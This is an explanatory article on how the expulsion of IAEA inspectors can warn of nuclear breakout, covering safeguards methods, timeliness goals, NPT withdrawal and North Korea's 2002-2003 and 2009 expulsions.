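# Expulsion of international inspectors as a warning of breakout

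## What inspectors watch, and what counts as timely warning

A state expels international inspectors when it orders them to leave after accepting outside monitoring of its nuclear programme. "End of access" is a wider term for any step by which a state stops such monitoring, from switching off one camera to sending every inspector home. These steps worry other governments because any of them may mark a breakout, a state's move to acquire a forbidden capability after giving up or breaking its limits. North Korea ordered inspectors out in 2002 and again in 2009, inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and Iran began to cut back monitoring in 2021. In each case, other states had to decide whether the warning had come early enough for them to respond. The same question arises for proposed agreements on advanced AI, under which outsiders would monitor the computing power that trains and runs it.

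The inspectors in most of this history come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body that inspects civil nuclear programmes. Its accounting, inspections, seals and cameras are together called safeguards, and they are meant to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by treaty offer selected facilities for safeguards. Nearly all the others have agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material, declared or not.

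### Accounts, seals and cameras

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records what nuclear material comes in, what goes out and what remains, and inspectors compare the books with the material itself. The IAEA (2022), in the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the basic equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock at the beginning of a period (PB), plus everything added (X), minus everything removed (Y), minus the stock that the operator measures at the end (PE). At a reactor, where fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, it almost never is, because no measurement is exact. The agency expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium.

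A small percentage error in accounting for plutonium can amount to enough for a bomb. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) considered a small plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. About 1 per cent of such fuel is plutonium, or 800 kg, so an error of 0.5 to 1 per cent is 4 to 8 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. Accounting alone is therefore not enough at large plants, and the agency also uses other methods.

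The IAEA's director general appoints inspectors, its board approves them, and the state concerned must agree to each one. About 275 inspectors cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's *Bulletin*. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where a site holds plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some visits without notice. On site they read the records, weigh and sample material, and measure its radiation. They also wipe surfaces with clean cloth, because a plant that has secretly made highly enriched uranium tends to leave microscopic particles of it behind, and laboratories can identify single particles.

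Inspectors rely on seals and cameras when they are not present. A seal joins the moving parts of a container or door so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Simple seals carry unique markings that an inspector checks later. Electronic seals run a battery-powered signal around a loop, often of optical fibre, and log every opening. Inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Cameras in tamper-indicating housings record long operations such as reactor refuelling, which can take weeks, and some send their data straight to the agency, according to another IAEA article. Radiation detectors count spent fuel as it moves.

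Together these methods give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment are. The equation above shows why inspectors can't simply repair that record after a gap. When they return, they can measure PE, the stock in front of them, but not X and Y, what the plant produced and what left it while they were away. They have to take X and Y from the operator's logs, and an operator who has removed 10 kg can balance the books by recording 10 kg less production. Inspectors can establish a new starting inventory, and the accounts work again from that day, but they still have to partly trust the operator about the period they missed.

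The difficulty is even greater for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because they contain no nuclear material when they leave the workshop, so material accounts do not cover their manufacture. If a camera in the workshop stops, inspectors can only guess how many machines are built afterwards. When a recording went missing from an Iranian workshop, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency was "not in a position to recover continuity of knowledge". He later said that nobody can enter a new agreement without knowing the baseline, according to Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts.

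Seals can break by accident and cameras can fail, however, and the IAEA cautions that such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. Inspectors normally respond by measuring the material again. If the state has expelled them, they cannot do so, and other governments can no longer check their suspicions on the ground.

### Plutonium and enriched uranium

One of the two ways to get material for a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms when uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, absorbs a neutron in a reactor and then decays. It stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically, which is called reprocessing. Operators usually let power-reactor fuel cool for at least 180 days before reprocessing it. Cochran notes that the American wartime programme waited only 32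 to 50 days with lightly used fuel, and had plutonium within a week of starting each batch. He also cites a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which a small, crude reprocessing plant begins work four to six months after construction starts and yields its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. Though only a paper estimate, this explains why inspectors pay attention to ponds of spent fuel. When North Korea broke the seals on such a pond, the IAEA (2002) described seals and surveillance there as essential to confirming that the fuel had not gone to weapons.

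The other route is enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and plants link them in groups called cascades. Uranium is low-enriched below 20 per cent uranium-235 and highly enriched at 20 per cent or above; weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material, since an operator can feed the output of one cascade into another until the gas reaches the desired level. The nuclear engineer Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, estimates that a centrifuge plant settles into steady production within a matter of hours after such a change. Collecting enough for a bomb takes much longer, but a state that starts with already enriched uranium needs far less work than one that starts with natural uranium.

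Either route can serve an open or a covert breakout. A breakout is open if the state declares it or others can see it, as when the state takes over a plant that inspectors have been watching and uses it to make weapons material. It is covert if the state hides it, for example by skimming plutonium in amounts too small to show up in the accounts or by building a second, undeclared plant. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year would occupy about 500 square metres, draw less than 100 kilowatts and release very little into the air. He added that the inspection methods of the time could not show whether a declared plant was making more low-enriched uranium than its operator admitted, and that a hidden plant fed with the surplus could be even smaller.

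Expelling inspectors is of limited use as a warning. It draws attention to an open breakout at a known site, but a covert breakout may run while inspectors are still in the country, in which case the expulsion comes late or not at all.

### Significant quantities, conversion times and timeliness goals

The standard safeguards agreement under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) states that the aim of safeguards is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". It does not give numbers for "timely" or "significant". In 1977, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures for both as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted them in its working practice.

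A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (about 28 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction).

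Cochran and his colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, think the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are far too high and have proposed dividing them by about eight. By their estimate, low-skill designers could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, and high-skill designers could do it with 3 kg or 5 kg. Cochran also points out that 375 kg of uranium at 20 per cent contains 75 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity by the low-enriched measure. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kg at 93.5 per cent, or roughly three significant quantities by the highly enriched measure. Nobody outside a weapons programme can easily test the council's estimates. But if they are even partly right, a state that holds "one significant quantity" may hold enough for several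 bombs, and any estimate of its breakout time is too long.

The second working figure is the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA calculates it for a severe case in which all the necessary plants exist, the state has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and it has already built and tested the rest of the device. The estimate excludes transport and final assembly. The agency also sets a timeliness goal, its target for how soon inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion. Cochran reproduces the goals from the 2001 edition of the glossary, and the 2022 edition still relates the frequency of inspections to such goals.

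| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 3–12 months | One year |

Impure compounds and scrap also fall in the one-to-three-week range, towards the upper end. The goals in the table apply to states where the agency has not yet concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. For other states, it may accept longer goals.

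Cochran compared the shortest conversion time with the making of the Hiroshima bomb in 1945, whose designers had also finished and tested the other components before all the uranium was ready. He reconstructed production at Oak Ridge, allowed two days for each shipment to Los Alamos, and concluded that the laboratory must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. He found the one-month goal puzzling because a state with bomb material in metal form could finish its parts before inspectors were due to notice the loss. Actual inspections, he wrote, come less often than the goals require. He also doubted that either figure left enough time for diplomacy.

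These goals set how quickly inspectors should discover something a state is hiding. When a state expels the inspectors, everyone learns of it the same day, and the problem becomes what other governments can do in the time that remains.

The usual measure of that time is breakout time, the time from the start of a breakout to the forbidden capability. For nuclear programmes, this normally means the time until the state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not a finished weapon. Conversion time measures a different period. A state that already has enough separated plutonium in store has a breakout time of zero, but it must still shape the metal and assemble the device. Comparisons between countries are misleading when one figure measures the time to obtain the material and the other the time to build the weapon.

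### Clarity and time

Two tests can show how good a warning the end of access gives. One concerns clarity: how much likelier is a breakout, given that the state has ended access? In the language of probability,

odds of breakout afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of ending access if breaking out ÷ chance of ending access if not)

The fraction on the right measures how strongly an expulsion points to breakout. If states almost never remove inspectors except to build a bomb, the fraction is large and an expulsion settles the question. If they also remove inspectors to gain a bargaining chip, protest against sanctions or hide something unrelated, it is smaller, and a government that was unsure before has reason to remain unsure. The odds beforehand also matter. An expulsion should alarm a neighbour more when it comes from a state with a stock of separated plutonium and a record of concealment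 than from a state with one small research reactor.

The other test concerns time. Other governments can act in time only if something is left over after this subtraction:

margin = breakout time − head start − time to decide − time for the response to work

The head start is the progress a state has made between beginning its breakout and others learning of it. This excludes material the state stockpiled openly under inspection, because that material has already shortened the breakout time. The time to decide includes time spent arguing over what the evidence means. The time for the response to work may be days for an air strike and many months for economic pressure.

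Warning is timely here if other governments' response can take effect with time to spare before a state has enough material for a bomb. Suppose the state needs 12 weeks to produce that material and has already worked in secret for 4 of them when it expels the inspectors. That leaves a response window of 8 weeks, during which other governments can still act to restore their position. If they take 3 weeks to decide and their measures take 8 weeks to work, they are 3 weeks late (12 − 4 − 3 − 8 = −3). Without the state's head start, they would have had a week to spare.

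The end of access also makes every number in the sum less certain. Other states then rely on national technical means, meaning their own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. An article from Georgia Tech lists satellite images, airborne traces such as xenon, and seismic readings among the remaining sources. Satellite images may show building work or steam from a reactor, but not how many centrifuges are under a roof. Seismic instruments can detect a nuclear test, but that is too late for a warning because the breakout has already succeeded.

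### Safeguards duties and the right to withdraw

The legal duty to admit inspectors comes from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, it agrees to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty does not prohibit reprocessing or enrichment by name, and Article IV affirms a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state can therefore build up much of what a bomb requires while remaining under inspection and complying with the treaty. If it bars inspectors while still a party, it breaks its safeguards agreement and, Cochran argues, Article III. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, can then report the matter to the UN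 Security Council.

A state may also withdraw from the treaty under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months in advance and say what those events are. The article gives no other body the power to refuse the withdrawal.

The notice period formally gives other governments three months in which the state remains bound by its promises. The IAEA assumes that a state could turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so a state that held such material and ignored its obligations could finish the parts well before its notice expired. Article X does not mention inspectors, and it does not say what happens to the plants and material that a state acquired under safeguards once it has withdrawn. The length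 of the notice has also been disputed. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that North Korea claimed in January 2003 that it owed the other parties no further notice.

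## North Korea, 2002–2003: expulsion followed by a bomb

North Korea based that claim on a notice it had given ten years earlier. It joined the NPT in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs of undeclared plutonium. When the IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In May 1994 operators at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 km north of Pyongyang, shut down a small reactor and unloaded some 8,000 fuel rods containing plutonium. Robert Alvarez (2020), an American official who later helped to secure the rods, recalled that the United States and North Korea had been preparing for war. In October 1994 they signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea froze its reactors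 and its reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. The United States promised two power reactors less suited to making bomb material and, until they were ready, 500,000 tonnes of heating oil a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Technicians from both countries packed the rods into 400 steel canisters in a cooling pond.

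The arrangement broke down after October 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (Hecker, 2004) describes the dispute as a difference between what North Korean officials believed they had said at a meeting on 4 October and what the Americans believed they had heard. North Korean officials told Siegfried Hecker, a scientist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, in 2004 that no such programme existed, but North Korea showed visitors an enrichment plant in 2010. On 14 November 2002 the American-led consortium delivering the oil decided to stop shipments from December. Each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first.

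### How the monitoring ended

On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it would lift the freeze and restart its plants to generate electricity. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone. The letters that followed, set out in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), show that the agency did not object to the restart itself. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, offered to move from monitoring a freeze to inspecting working plants, as North Korea's safeguards agreement required, and asked for time to work out which cameras could be removed. North Korea replied on 14 December that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States, and invited the inspectors to collect their equipment.

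A week later North Korea began to remove the monitoring equipment itself. On 21 December its staff cut most of the seals and disabled surveillance equipment at the reactor. That day ElBaradei's office sent a list of the equipment that had to stay. On 22 December the staff cut every seal and disabled every camera at the pond that held the 8,000 rods. They broke seals at the fuel fabrication plant on 23 December, and by the next day they had also broken seals at the reprocessing plant, where the agency had been guarding a small amount of separated plutonium. They told the inspectors that the reactor would run again within one to two months. The reactor needed 8,000 fresh fuel rods, and by 27 December workers had moved about 2,000 to a store at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Orders Ouster of Nuclear Inspectors*.

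On 27 December, North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave. It argued that they had come to monitor a freeze and that their mission had ended with it. It added that it would prepare the reprocessing plant to handle spent fuel from power stations it had not finished building. The Los Angeles Times noted that North Korea's public statement did not mention the fuel rods already in the pond. ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement still applied and that inspectors needed to be present when the reactor and the reprocessing plant started up. On 28 December, officials told the inspectors that North Korea would not respond, and the last two inspectors left on 31 December.

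Before they left, the inspectors saw North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. According to the IAEA, about a hundred officials and workers watched the monitoring equipment being disabled. The inspectors recovered the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras and took the cut metal seals home. They had seen the end of monitoring and preparations to refuel a reactor, neither of which is weapons work in itself. After they left, the agency could no longer say where the plutonium was.

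On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, when the notice it gave in 1993 would run out. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), the general view was that it had to give a full new notice, which would run until 10 April. In a statement issued by the state news agency KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), the government declared itself free of its safeguards agreement but denied any "intention to produce nuclear weapons". It offered to let the United States, but not the IAEA, verify this if Washington gave up its "hostile policy".

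### Forecasts and results

ElBaradei told CNN on 28 December that his agency was "completely out" of North Korea. He expected both the reactor and the reprocessing plant, which worried him more, to start "in the next month or two", according to the IAEA's *News Update on North Korea, 30 December 2002* (2002).

American officials thought the reactor would need a year to 18 months of work. On 6 February, 41 days after the expulsion order, North Korea announced that the reactor was running. Sharon Squassoni (2003) noted in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, an analysis for the US Congress, that commercial satellite pictures showed activity there in March. ElBaradei's forecast for the reactor was therefore much more accurate.

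But the reactor makes only about 6 kg of plutonium a year, while the rods in the pond already held an estimated 25 to 30 kg. By the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kg, that is enough for three bombs. The CIA forecast five or six by mid-2003, which implies about 5 kg for each, and it thought that North Korea might already have one or two from earlier work. Squassoni set out how long the steps could take:

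- one to three months to prepare the plant and the fuel
- three to five months to separate the plutonium
- one to two months to turn it into metal and shape a weapon

The schedules thus ranged from five or six months to about ten. IAEA officials, however, thought the plant might need two years to separate 25 kg. It was an old design, and in its only known test, in 1990, it had lost almost 30 per cent of the plutonium to the waste.

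North Korea later claimed to have done far better. Staff at Yongbyon told Hecker that they had reprocessed all 8,000 rods in one run, from mid-January to the end of June 2003. Their figures are at least consistent with each other. The rods weighed about 50 tonnes, so at the stated 375 kg a day the plant would have needed 133 days, which fits within the run of about 166 days. If plutonium came out at a steady rate, the first 5 kg, enough for a bomb on the CIA's implied figure, was ready by mid-February, and the first 8 kg was ready around the beginning of March, about nine weeks after the inspectors left.

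Other governments could not confirm any of this as it happened. Satellite images showed trucks moving at Yongbyon in late January, but not whether they carried spent fuel. On 17 April North Korea announced that it was successfully reprocessing the rods, then softened the wording within a week. At talks in Beijing from 23 to 25 April, its diplomats told the Americans that the work was complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology*. In July they gave the completion date as 30 June, which would make the claim in Beijing false.

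Sensors offered some independent evidence, because reprocessing releases krypton-85, a gas that can drift far from the plant. Squassoni reported that early measurements were inconclusive and that later ones suggested some reprocessing had taken place, though perhaps at a second, unknown site. In October, nine months after the expulsion, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, was still not persuaded. After North Korea repeated its claim, he said that the United States had no evidence that North Korea had reprocessed the rods, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says Fuel Rods Processed for Nuclear Bombs* (2003).

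North Korea then tried to prove its case by admitting five unofficial American visitors, including Hecker, to Yongbyon on 8 January 2004. He found the reactor running and the pond empty of fuel. Some canisters were missing, others stood open, and a closed one he chose at random was empty. His hosts also handed him a glass jar containing what they said was 200 g of plutonium metal from the recent run. It felt heavy and slightly warm in the cold building, and a Geiger counter detected radiation near the box it came in.

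Hecker told the US Senate that everything he saw was consistent with plutonium, but that he could not prove it with the simple tools he had. Only a laboratory could have shown whether the metal dated from 2003. He could not rule out that North Korea had moved the rods and stored them elsewhere, although this would have been a serious safety hazard. He also saw no evidence that North Korea could turn the metal into a working bomb.

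North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons, and it reprocessed a second load of fuel that year. On 9 October 2006 it tested a device underground. American analysts confirmed from radioactive debris in the air that the explosion was nuclear and put its yield at under 1 kiloton, compared with about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb. *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (Hecker, 2006) says North Korea had told China to expect about 4 kilotons. Hecker estimated that North Korea had separated 40 to 50 kg of plutonium before the test and used about 6 kg in it.

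If North Korea's account of 2003 is true, the CIA's forecast therefore looks roughly right about the material. It is unknown whether North Korea had put any of that material in a usable weapon by mid-2003. The test came more than three years after the claimed end of reprocessing, and either technical trouble or a political decision to wait could explain the delay.

### The response

The IAEA's Board of Governors met on 6 January 2003 and called on North Korea to comply with safeguards. It gave ElBaradei no deadline, but said that continued refusal would put the country in further breach. On 12 February it declared North Korea in further breach and reported the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA 2003). The Board had acted quickly by diplomatic standards, but by its own account North Korea had already been separating plutonium for about four weeks.

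The Council met on the matter eight weeks later, on 9 April, the day before North Korea's withdrawal took effect by the usual count, and issued no statement. American officials had wanted a statement condemning the withdrawal, the reactor restart and the preparations for reprocessing. China and Russia opposed it for fear of making the crisis worse, according to RFE/RL (2003). China had skipped the other permanent members' meetings on the subject for weeks, CBS News reported, and North Korea had warned that it would regard sanctions as a declaration of war.

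The United States did not push hard either. Its ambassador said he was satisfied with the meeting, according to VOA's *Security Council Fails to Agree on Statement Condemning N. Korea's Nuclear Program* (2003). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2003) concluded that Washington had put North Korea on the agenda without pressing for action.

One reason was that the Bush administration was preparing for a war in Iraq, which began in March, and wanted the Council's attention for that. Leon Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003* records a senior official's explanation in January that taking North Korea to the Council too soon would leave its members "overwhelmed by too many problems at once". Another official was prepared to "accept North Korea having a few more nuclear weapons" while the United States isolated the regime and waited for it to weaken. Powell had already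 said on 29 December that the situation was "not a crisis".

Even without Iraq, the United States had poor options. North Korea had forces 30 miles from Seoul that could quickly bombard civilian areas, and South Korea's president-elect, Roh Moo-hyun, opposed an American attack. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002* documents that officials in Seoul, Tokyo and Moscow preferred dialogue to pressure. The United States was unwilling to attack, refused to offer anything new in return for promises North Korea had already made, and lacked the partners for the economic pressure it favoured.

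Talks between the United States, North Korea and China resumed in April 2003. South Korea, Japan and Russia joined them in August for the first round of the Six-Party Talks. The Security Council did not impose its first binding sanctions until 14 October 2006, in Resolution 1718, five days after the nuclear test.

| Date | Event | Time since the expulsion order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2003 | IAEA Board calls on North Korea to comply | 10 days |
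| Mid-January | North Korea starts reprocessing, by its own account | About 3 weeks |
| 6 February | North Korea announces that the reactor is running | 41 days |
| 12 February | Board reports the case to the Security Council | 47 days |
| 9 April | Council meets and issues no statement | 103 days |
| 30 June | North Korea finishes reprocessing, by its own account | 185 days |
| August | First round of the Six-Party Talks | 8 months |
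| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 3 years 9 months |
| 14 October 2006 | First binding UN sanctions | 3 years 9 months |

Other countries had far less time to keep North Korea from getting the plutonium than the gap between the order and the test suggests. While the rods were in the pond, outsiders knew where they were, and inspectors could have returned to count them. Once North Korea had separated the plutonium, it could hide a bomb's worth almost anywhere. According to the dates North Korea gave, the best opportunity to act closed gradually between mid-January and the end of June, and the only formal decision in those months was the Board's referral.

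### Warning or bargaining move

North Korea consistently blamed the United States. It cited the loss of the oil, President Bush's inclusion of the country in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and what it took to be American plans for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. After the invasion of Iraq, the ruling party wrote in a commentary of the need to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq", according to the Acronym Institute. After the 2006 test, North Korean officials told Hecker that it would not have happened without American pressure.

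The official reason for the restart, electricity, was weak. Experts consulted by the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Ratchets Up Its Nuclear Efforts* gave it no credence because the reactor was too small to matter as a power station. Hecker's hosts said the reactor had become the nearby town's main source of heat after the oil stopped, but heating a town does not require unsealing old fuel or reprocessing it. North Korea also said it was preparing for future fuel from two larger reactors, but those were years from completion. North Korea had also turned down ElBaradei's offer to let it run the small reactor with inspectors present.

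That refusal is good evidence against the energy explanation. It is much weaker evidence of a decision to build bombs, since a government that wanted to alarm Washington into a deal would have refused too. Several signs suggest that North Korea wanted a deal. It announced each step in advance and acted in full view of the inspectors. It said it might reverse its withdrawal from the NPT if the oil shipments resumed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). When it announced the withdrawal, one of its diplomats at the UN was in touch with Bill Richardson, the governor of New Mexico and a former American negotiator. When Richardson objected, the diplomat told him that "these are just tactics" to improve North Korea's negotiating position. Sigal takes the exchange from Richardson's memoirs, so it rests on Richardson's recollection alone, and a diplomat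 abroad may not have known what his government had decided.

The way North Korean staff disabled the cameras might also have been a signal. The writers Don Oberdorfer and Robert Carlin, whom Sigal cites, found it curious that the staff had only covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, almost as if they expected the inspectors to come back. This is suggestive at most, because North Korea gave up nothing by leaving the cameras intact, and the staff still disabled all of them.

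The case for a planned breakout rests more on preparation. Squassoni cites reports of maintenance at the reprocessing plant during 2002 and of a Chinese shipment in December of 20 tons of tributyl phosphate, a chemical used to separate plutonium. Neither report is conclusive, and North Korean officials later said they made the chemical themselves. But if the plant did begin work in mid-January, it must have been close to ready when the inspectors left. North Korea got this head start even with inspectors living at the site, because maintaining a frozen plant looks much the same whether its owner intends to use it or only to threaten to.

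North Korean officials have given different accounts of when the country decided to build weapons. Kim Gye Gwan, the vice foreign minister, told Hecker's group in 2004 that North Korea had first meant to store the plutonium safely, and had "changed the purpose" when American hostility grew. In 2006 the director of Yongbyon suggested an earlier date. He told Hecker that after the oil cut-off in November 2002 they had decided to restart the reactor and had redesigned the reprocessing plant to produce plutonium metal, the form needed for a bomb. If he was describing a single decision, North Korea was planning for weapons before any inspector left. But he may have combined two separate decisions, and both men had an interest in presenting the programme as a reaction to the United States.

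The evidence best fits a government that wanted a deal but was prepared to have the bomb if none came. At least at first, both aims required the same actions. A threat to reprocess the fuel rods was useful in negotiations only if North Korea could carry it out, and every step that made the threat more credible also brought the country closer to extracting plutonium. Other governments could therefore see that the rods were at risk of being reprocessed without knowing which aim came first.

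American leaders mostly read the expulsion as a bargaining move, so they felt less urgency. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, wrote to colleagues on 26 December that North Korea was trying to "blackmail us into negotiations" and that the best answer was to stay calm and firm. Refusing blackmail can be reasonable, but the threat may still be real. In early January South Korea proposed a deal to test whether North Korea would settle. The United States would resume oil shipments and give security assurances, North Korea would abandon its plutonium programme, and talks on uranium would wait. The United States and Japan turned the idea down, according to a news report that Sigal cites. They had reason to, since the plan would have rewarded North Korea while leaving the suspected enrichment programme for later. Because they refused, nobody can say whether North Korea would have accepted.

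On 9 December 2003 North Korea proposed another freeze. A month later, Kim told the American visitors that the lost time had not benefited the United States. A freeze in December 2002 would have kept 25 to 30 kg of plutonium in spent fuel at a known site. A freeze a year later could have stopped the reactor from making more, but other governments would have had to find the plutonium that North Korea said it had already separated.

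## North Korea, 2009: expulsion by a state that already had the bomb

Inspectors returned to Yongbyon on 14 July 2007, four and a half years after they had left and nine months after North Korea's first nuclear test. At the Six-Party Talks that February, the parties had agreed that North Korea would shut down and seal the site as a first step towards giving up its nuclear programme. The inspectors worked under what the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007) calls an "ad hoc" arrangement, which covered five installations and fell short of full safeguards.

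At the small reactor, the inspectors placed seals, cameras and radiation detectors over the core and along the routes fuel could take out of it. They sealed or filmed the main equipment at the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant. North Korea agreed to let them into any location at these three facilities. They also periodically visited two larger reactors, where construction had stopped before 2002.

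The inspectors found that North Korea had altered the reprocessing plant since 2002. The plant could now turn plutonium into metal and cast it, which fits what the director of Yongbyon had told Hecker in 2006. North Korea said any further work on the metal took place elsewhere, where the arrangement gave the inspectors no access. The inspectors could tell whether Yongbyon was making more plutonium, but not where the existing plutonium was or whether North Korea was enriching uranium in secret.

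### Access closed and restored, 2008

In October 2007 North Korea promised to disable its main plants, putting them temporarily out of action, and to declare its nuclear activities. The other parties, except Japan, promised energy aid, and the United States also agreed to move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. North Korea submitted its declaration on 26 June 2008 and destroyed the reactor's cooling tower the next day, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2008).

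The two governments then disagreed over how to verify the declaration. North Korea reportedly declared about 37 kg of plutonium, while American estimates were as high as 50 kg. *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* (Crail, 2008) explains that Washington wanted inspectors to have access on request to any site in the country and would not change the terrorism list until the two sides had agreed on verification. North Korea replied that the October agreement did not mention verification, and compared such inspections to those in Iraq before the 2003 war.

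North Korea stopped the disablement work in mid-August, with 8 of 11 steps complete. On 22 September it asked the inspectors to remove their seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant for tests that would "not involve nuclear material", according to Dawn's *N Korea asks IAEA to remove seals from plant*. Two days later, when the equipment was gone, North Korea told the inspectors that it would introduce nuclear material within a week and that they could no longer enter the plant (IAEA, 2008).

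The threat was real, though the timetable was probably too short. Operators had already removed 4,740 of the reactor's 8,000 spent fuel rods from the core. The full load contained 7 to 10 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. Hecker told Crail that the plant would need "a month or so" to restart once workers had reinstalled its equipment. The IAEA's seals were still on the rods on 24 September, so other governments would probably have had one more warning before reprocessing began.

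On 9 October North Korea closed all of Yongbyon's facilities to the inspectors but let them stay at the site, the IAEA (2008) said. Two days later the United States took North Korea off the terrorism list in return for a draft verification agreement. The agreement let inspectors visit undeclared sites only "based on mutual consent", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., NK Agree on Draft Verification Plan* (2008). On 13 October North Korea reopened the reactor and the two plants to the inspectors and allowed them to put back their seals and cameras, the IAEA (2008) confirmed. North Korea's foreign ministry described the exchange as "action for action".

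The crisis over access lasted three weeks, and its outcome suggests that North Korea had ended access mainly to get off the list. This motive was hard to see beforehand. On 19 September North Korea said it no longer cared about the list and would "go its own way". Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, admitted that day that he could not tell whether this was a change of policy or a negotiating tactic.

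The reversal was easy partly because North Korea had kept the inspectors nearby and had not yet reprocessed the fuel. But North Korea kept some of its gains. Arms Control Today reported that by 17 October it had redone the disablement work at the reactor, but not all of it at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.

### The expulsion of April 2009

On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket. It claimed to have put a satellite into orbit, but foreign observers said the payload fell into the Pacific. On 13 April the UN Security Council condemned the launch as a breach of Resolution 1718, adopted after the 2006 nuclear test, and said it would adjust the sanctions by the end of the month, according to UN News' *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea*.

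North Korea responded the next day by telling the inspectors at Yongbyon that it was ending all cooperation with the IAEA and that they must remove their equipment and leave the country as soon as possible. In the same message, it said that it would restart all its facilities and reprocess the spent fuel, the IAEA (2009) reported. It also declared that it would never return to the Six-Party Talks. The inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves on 15 April and left on 16 April, according to a further IAEA statement (2009). North Korea separately ordered out a team of American experts working at Yongbyon.

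NK Brief's *Monthly Recap* (2009) reports that on 24 April the Council's sanctions committee banned dealings with three North Korean companies, and North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing. The announcement came only 10 days after the expulsion order. If it was true, North Korea may have moved this quickly partly because the plant had not been fully disabled. The recap also reports that on 29 April North Korea threatened a second nuclear test unless the Council apologised. North Korea carried out the test on 25 May, 41 days after the order.

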